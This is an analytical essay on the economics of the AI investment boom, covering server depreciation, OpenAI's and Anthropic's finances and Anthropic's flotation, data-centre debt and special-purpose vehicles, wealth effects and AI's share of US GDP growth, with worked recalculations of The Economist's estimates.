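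None of the five companies (the fifth was Meta) publishes the current book value of its servers, so The Economist estimated it. It took the gross value of their computing equipment, multiplied it by the ratio of net to gross value for all their plant, and assumed that half of the result was servers. It then calculated how much profit would fall if the servers lasted three years, two years or one, and multiplied the fall by the companies' ratio of market value to pre-tax profit, which was about 30. Its results imply that the servers were worth roughly $160bn and were assumed to last about six years. Readers can use these figures to reproduce the calculation.

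| Assumed life | Yearly charge on $160bn | Extra charge | Extra charge × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $27bn | none | none |
| 3 years | $53bn | about $26bn | about $780bn |
| 2 years | $80bn | $53bn | $1.6trn |
| 1 year | $160bn | $133bn | $4trn |

The $4trn in the headline is far too high for servers worth $160bn. Multiplying a yearly cost by 30 is reasonable only if the cost recurs indefinitely, which here would mean the companies replaced every server every year. If the servers became worthless, shareholders would lose only the $160bn. The Economist accepted that a one-year lifespan was unrealistic, because old chips can do less demanding work. The article also included a more useful estimate from Barclays, a bank, that realistic depreciation would take 5-10% off earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

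How long servers last matters more now than it did in 2025. If half of the $750bn that hyperscalers are spending in 2026 goes on servers, a life of three years instead of six adds about $62bn to the yearly depreciation charge, more than twice The Economist's figure for the entire stock of servers in 2025.

Nobody yet knows the true lifespan of AI chips. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts it at one to three years, but invites corrections. Gautam Bhandari of I Squared Capital, an infrastructure investor, told The Economist for an article on the "murky economics" of data centres that innovation might outpace the life of the assets. The market in late 2026 suggests otherwise. Anthropic told investors that computing power on short contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in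 the third quarter*. When customers are that short of capacity, even old chips can probably cover their costs, though this would be much harder in a glut.

### Why expecting a fall was no reason to sell

By November 2025 most professional investors thought hopes for AI had become too optimistic, but most of them still held their shares. The Economist's *Why investors are increasingly fatalistic* (23 November 2025) tried to explain why. Nvidia had just reported record quarterly sales of $57bn, and the next day its shares fell by 3%. The VIX, a measure of how far traders expect American shares to move, swung from 19 to 28 in under three hours; it normally changes by a point or two in a day.

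The explanation was the memory of the dotcom boom. Between the start of 1995 and the peak in 2000, the Nasdaq fell by more than 10% at least 12 times, but investors who held their shares throughout gained nearly 1,100%. That figure matches the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial firms. The broader Nasdaq Composite rose by about 570%. Someone who sold at the first sign of trouble would have been right that shares were going to fall, but would have missed most of the gain.

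This argument is flawed because it stops at the peak. An investment of $100 grew to nearly $1,200, but the index then lost about 80% by late 2002, leaving roughly $240. That is still a good result for someone who bought in 1995, but someone who bought halfway up, when the same holding cost $600, lost 60%. The history therefore supports holding on for people who bought early, but doesn't help those deciding whether to buy. The Economist said only that selling "could prove a mistake", which is fair.

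There was also a reasonable case that share prices were not absurd. J.P. Morgan's asset-management arm calculated in December 2025 that 42 AI-related shares in the S&P 500 had risen by 190% since ChatGPT's launch, while the companies' earnings had risen by 153%. Investors were therefore paying only about 15% more for each dollar of earnings. The weakness of this argument, as in 2024, is that much of those earnings came from other companies' capital spending. Nvidia's sales kept rising in 2026, which confirms that its customers were still spending but not that those customers' own sales were growing.

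### The model-makers' accounts

The best evidence on final customers comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, though people could mostly only guess at their results when The Economist was writing. In late 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $13bn that year and $30bn the next, losses of more than $40bn by 2027 and a profit in 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025).

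OpenAI hit the first target almost exactly. Its revenue rose from $3.7bn in 2024 to $13.07bn in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives a larger loss of $38.5bn. That figure must include items beyond day-to-day operations, since $34bn of spending less $13bn of revenue leaves a loss of $21bn. For 2026 OpenAI now expects $35bn of revenue, a sixth more than it had forecast. But it also expects to burn $45bn of cash, about 80% more than planned, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. For 2027 it forecasts $105bn of revenue and another $40bn of cash burn.

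Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI on sales and is much closer to breaking even. The figures below are from Nolan, Dina, and a second article by Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $17bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | about $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
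| Operating margin, leaving out share-based pay and some other costs | −109% | 15% |

The revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some. Anthropic's net loss of $104bn for the first nine months of 2026 means little, because most of it came from a change in the value of notes that convert into shares and related liabilities, according to a report excerpted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. Such notes become a bigger liability when the company's value rises.

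Together the two companies were taking in about $108bn a year by the third quarter, more than twice the $50bn The Economist had counted for all the leading Western firms a year earlier. Their combined revenue had grown more than fivefold in that time. The Economist's count was probably fair, but within months it was out of date as a guide to what AI could earn. Still, $108bn is a sixth of J.P. Morgan's $650bn. Even doubling every year, revenue would take more than two and a half years to reach that target, and the capital spending on which the target was based has kept rising. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895bn, mostly on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at its current rate. Customers may also resist paying. Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*, reported an economist's argument during October's sell-off that firms were seeing a slow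 payoff from AI and would become reluctant to pay for it.

Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq in November 2026, finally giving investors a public price for a model-maker. It raised a record $81.3bn, beating the $75bn that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together the two flotations matched the $156bn raised by all companies that went public in America in 2021. The Economist had listed a rush of new listings as a sign of mania, although these were two very large firms rather than many small, risky ones.

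Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, even as American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By early December the company's value had fallen to $1.4trn, from $1.5trn at the offer price, so anyone who bought at the first day's close had lost about a fifth in two weeks. To justify a value of $1.4trn at 25 times profit and a 25% profit margin, Anthropic would need about $224bn of yearly revenue, 3.3 times the current rate. Its quarterly revenue grew by a larger multiple than that between the first and third quarters of 2026, but growth is slowing, and price cuts and discounts reduced its latest quarterly revenue by about $600m.

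## From cash to debt: how much damage the paper thought a crash would do

In May 2024 The Economist expected society to lose little from a bust. The technology giants were then paying for most AI investment from their own profits. Over the next two years they began to borrow, and the paper became more worried about what a crash would do. If Anthropic's shares fall, usually only their owners lose money, but a borrower who can't repay passes the loss to a lender, who may owe money to somebody else.

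### The $1.5trn gap

The Economist's Schumpeter column of 31 July 2025, *Who will pay for the trillion-dollar AI boom?*, reported that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had generated $800bn of operating cash since 2023 and split it about evenly between capex and shareholders. But capex was growing faster than cash flow. Morgan Stanley put the shortfall at $1.5trn over three years, about half of what it expected the world to spend on data centres by the end of 2028.

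Borrowing was already rising. Technology firms with strong credit ratings borrowed 70% more in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Microsoft's finance leases, a type of debt that mostly relates to data centres, had nearly tripled since 2023 to $46bn, and another $93bn was not yet on its balance-sheet. Weaker companies were even keener to borrow. Fluidstack, a cloud startup, offered its chips as collateral. In a bust, that collateral would lose value just when lenders needed it, because everyone would be selling chips at once.

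Schumpeter worried most about the lenders. The columnist argued that shareholders can weather a crash, but banks and life insurers that hold highly rated debt they believe to be safe cannot. The difference is leverage, or investing with other people's money. Someone who puts $100 of savings into loans and loses 8% still has $92. An insurer with $100 of loans and $93 of promises to policyholders can't meet those promises after the same loss, and may have to sell other assets to raise cash.

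### Private credit and Meta's data centre in Louisiana

Much of the new money came from private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. Banks will readily arrange bonds for a company like Microsoft, but are reluctant to keep large loans to less creditworthy data-centre developers on their books. Private-credit firms, often funded by life insurers, make those loans themselves or buy them from the banks. Morgan Stanley expected them to be involved in $800bn of data-centre financing in the five years to 2030, about half of all the borrowing. These figures come from a January 2026 column in The Economist, which The Nightly republished as *Big tech's Frankenstein finance and BYO energy for data centres*.

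Many of the deals use a special-purpose vehicle, which Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose* describes as a separate legal entity that exists only to hold one project, including the building, the chips and the debt that pays for them. Meta used one to raise $30bn for Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana.

In a deal of this kind, the vehicle raises money from lenders and investors, builds the data centre and rents it to the technology company. The rent repays the lenders, and the company gets computing power while keeping the vehicle's debt off its own balance-sheet. Lenders may not want to depend on one building full of ageing chips, so the Hyperion deal also included debt guarantees. These pass risk back to the company that gives them, and someone who looks only at that company's reported debt could miss the risk.

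### A recession without a financial crisis

Despite the July column, The Economist concluded in its September 2025 leader that the financial system could probably absorb a crash, because most of the money still came from big tech's profits. It repeated this view in *How markets could topple the global economy*, a leader in the issue of 15 November 2025. It called the boom "mostly equity-financed" and thought the chances of a broad financial crisis were slim for now, but added that the financing was becoming more opaque.

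The leader expected the damage to come through American consumers instead. Stocks made up 21% of household wealth, about a quarter more than at the height of the dotcom boom, and AI-related assets accounted for nearly half of the past year's rise in Americans' wealth. A fall in stocks comparable to the dotcom bust would cut households' net worth by 8%. By "one rule of thumb", people would then cut their spending by the equivalent of 1.6% of GDP, enough to push America into recession. Europe and China would sell less to America, and foreigners, who had $18trn of exposure to American stocks, would feel poorer too.

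The Economist argued that the recession need not be deep. The one that followed the dotcom crash was shallow, the Federal Reserve had room to cut interest rates, and some governments would spend more. But the paper doubted that markets would allow France or Britain much extra borrowing, and it wasn't sure that investors would rush into the dollar as they usually do in a crisis.

### Rebuilding the 1.6%

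The leader did not show its working, but official data make it possible to reconstruct the sum:

fall in spending as a share of GDP = share of net worth lost × (net worth ÷ GDP) × spending cut per dollar lost

According to the Federal Reserve's *Balance Sheet of Households and Nonprofit Organizations* (2026), net worth was $175.6trn in mid-2025, almost six times America's GDP of about $30trn. An 8% loss is $14trn, and 1.6% of GDP is $480bn, so the rule of thumb must have been that people spend about 3.4 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose.

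In September The Economist had cited a figure four times as high, 14 cents. The table applies several estimates of this response, known as the wealth effect, to the same $14trn loss. Two come from *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy* (Ma, 2025). One is by Oxford Economics, a consultancy, and the other follows from J.P. Morgan's calculation that a $5trn gain on AI-linked stocks had raised yearly spending by $180bn. The lowest is an assumption by Knightley of ING, a bank, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth*.

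| Estimate | Cents per dollar | Spending lost, $bn | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, September 2025 | 14 | 1,970 | 6.6% |
| Oxford Economics, October 2025 | 5 | 700 | 2.3% |
| J.P. Morgan, October 2025 | 3.6 | 510 | 1.7% |
| The Economist, November 2025 (implied) | 3.4 | 480 | 1.6% |
| ING, 2026 | 1.5 | 210 | 0.7% |

At 14 cents, the fall in spending would be bigger than the drop in American output during the financial crisis of 2007-09, which was about 4%. A fall that large is inconsistent with a shallow recession. The November figure is much closer to other estimates. The economist Jared Bernstein puts the research consensus at 3-4 cents in econjared's *market driven macro fragilities*.

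ING's figure is low because rich people own most of the shares and change their spending less when their wealth changes. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve paper's estimate that the top fifth of households by income change their spending by 0.8 cents for each dollar change in their wealth, compared with about 7.5 cents for everyone else. But Moody's found that the top tenth of earners accounted for half of all spending in the second quarter of 2025, so even a modest change in their spending would matter.

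The same Federal Reserve table helps to explain why The Economist said in September that stocks were 30% of household wealth and in November that they were 21%. In mid-2025 households directly owned $41.5trn of shares, or 21% of their total assets. Including shares held through mutual funds, retirement accounts and life insurers, the total was $61trn, or 31%. (As a share of net worth, which deducts debts, the figures are 24% and 35%.) The narrower measure is reasonable if gains in a retirement account affect people's mood less than gains they see on a trading app, as The Economist suggested they might in October (in an article republished by The Nightly as *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks*). But it leaves out a third of the shares that Americans would lose money on in a crash. By the wider measure, stocks reached a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025,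 against about 27% at the dotcom peak, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

The 8% loss is also mild for a crash "comparable to the dotcom bust". It amounts to a 34% fall in households' directly held shares, or 23% in all their shares, whereas the S&P 500 fell by 49% between 2000 and 2002. If all $61trn of their shares fell by 49%, households would lose $30trn. If they spent 3.4 cents less for each dollar lost, they would cut spending by 3.4% of GDP, more than twice the leader's estimate.

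But losing 8% of net worth might not cause a recession. During 2022 the value of Americans' stocks fell by a quarter relative to GDP, about the same as the 23% fall implied by the leader. Consumption growth slowed but stayed positive, as The Economist had noted in October, though households then had savings left over from the pandemic. The economist Menzie Chinn works through a similar loss of $13.3trn in Econbrowser's *What If?* and gets a fall of about 3% in consumption, spread over several years. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think-tank, thought that even if the whole effect came in one year, it probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

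### How much of America's growth came from AI

A crash would also reduce investment in data centres, and The Economist's figures for how much growth depended on that investment varied widely. The July column quoted an estimate by Jason Thomas of Carlyle, an investment firm, that the spending boom had produced a third of America's growth in the latest quarter. Another article from the summer of 2025, which The Nightly republished as *How America's AI boom drives growth*, put the share over the past year at about a sixth, counting only computers, communications equipment and data centres, or 40% with grid upgrades and software added. The paper has also credited AI with all of the growth.

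That last claim is nearly right only for the first half of 2025, and only before subtracting imports. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 92% of growth in that period. The share was so high partly because there was little growth overall. The economy shrank at an annualised rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and grew by 3.8% in the second.

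Imports matter because of how statisticians measure GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100m on a data centre, including $60m on servers made in Taiwan and Mexico. Investment rises by $100m and imports by $60m, so American GDP rises by $40m. Subtracting imports removes the foreign production counted in the investment figure, and doesn't mean that the servers reduced American output.

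The table shows how much subtracting imports changes the estimate. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, estimated for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, a larger share than information technology contributed at the height of the dotcom boom. They did not subtract imports, but Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) did so in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

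| Source | Period | Net of imports? | AI's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlyle, in The Economist | Latest quarter, July 2025 | Not stated | A third |
| The Economist, narrow and broad measures | Year to summer 2025 | Not stated | A sixth; 40% |
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | No | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Yes | About 20% |
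| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |

Even 20% may be a little high. Carpinelli and colleagues put the net contribution at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points in the three quarters, or about 15% of growth over the whole period. They also warn that the contribution could be understated, because official statistics may not fully capture the value of American design work in chips made abroad for Nvidia.

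*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that the net figure also swings a lot from one quarter to the next. On its estimates, reported by Axios (2026), AI spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but only 0.14 after subtracting imports. In the following quarter it added 0.73 points after imports, about a third of all growth. A single quarter's figure, like the one in the July column, is therefore a poor guide to how much the economy depends on AI.

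In its November leader, The Economist used the import point to argue that the blow to consumers would "dwarf" any loss of AI investment. Some of the lost investment would also free up resources for others. In the summer the paper had observed that the boom was squeezing housebuilders by keeping interest rates and electricity prices high, and that both would probably fall if AI spending did.

### When the cash ran short

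By January 2026 The Economist was less confident about the financial system. The column on data-centre finance reported that Oracle had raised $66bn through special-purpose vehicles to support OpenAI, and that xAI, Elon Musk's model-maker, would lease $5.4bn of Nvidia chips from another such vehicle. Only a few firms were making reliable profits from AI. If that did not change, the columnist wrote, there was a risk of a "credit meltdown" that could rock the financial system and the wider economy.

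Lenders could take some comfort from rental prices at the time. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that a rack of 72 advanced chips cost about $4.5m to install, including its share of the building, and rented for $6.6m-10.1m a year at published prices. Operating costs were only about $0.2m, so a fully used rack could pay for itself within roughly a year. But big customers negotiate their own prices, and this calculation holds only while demand exceeds supply.

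On 14 May 2026 the Schumpeter column returned to the subject in *Big tech is sacrificing its cashflows to prop up the AI boom*. Profits at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were still rising because depreciation had not yet caught up with capex, but their free cash flow was falling. Analysts expected Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each to have negative free cash flow in at least one quarter of 2026. Schumpeter counted $800bn of annual capex, $260bn of bonds and $820bn of future lease payments, and rejected the earlier reassurances about the companies' finances.

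The leases make it harder for the companies to cut back. A firm that builds with its own cash can stop when demand weakens, but one that has signed a long lease generally has to keep paying. The size of the capital spending also weakens the November leader's claim about consumers. If the companies halved $800bn of spending, and half the cut fell on foreign suppliers, American output would fall by $200bn, or 0.7% of GDP. That would add more than two-fifths to the 1.6% loss the leader expected from consumers.

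On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. The Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4trn. This total, which is not a forecast of losses, covers six companies, among them SpaceX, and includes purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt and leases (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

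When companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4trn of value in one week in November, then recovered part of it, the Bank found little spillover into other markets. But its report also casts doubt on the idea that a recession need not be deep. Energy prices had pushed up inflation and expected interest rates, government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several rich countries, and rising debts had reduced governments' ability to respond to shocks. Central banks and finance ministries would have less freedom to help than The Economist had assumed a year earlier.

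The strongest companies, at least, still pay for most of the building with their own cash. In the second quarter of 2026 Google spent $1.15 on capex for every dollar of cash its operations generated, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America's biggest companies are burning cash on AI*. It covered the difference partly by borrowing and selling shares. Analysts expect free cash flow to be negative at Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in 2027. Oracle's was already negative in May 2026, and Schumpeter called it the weakest of the five.
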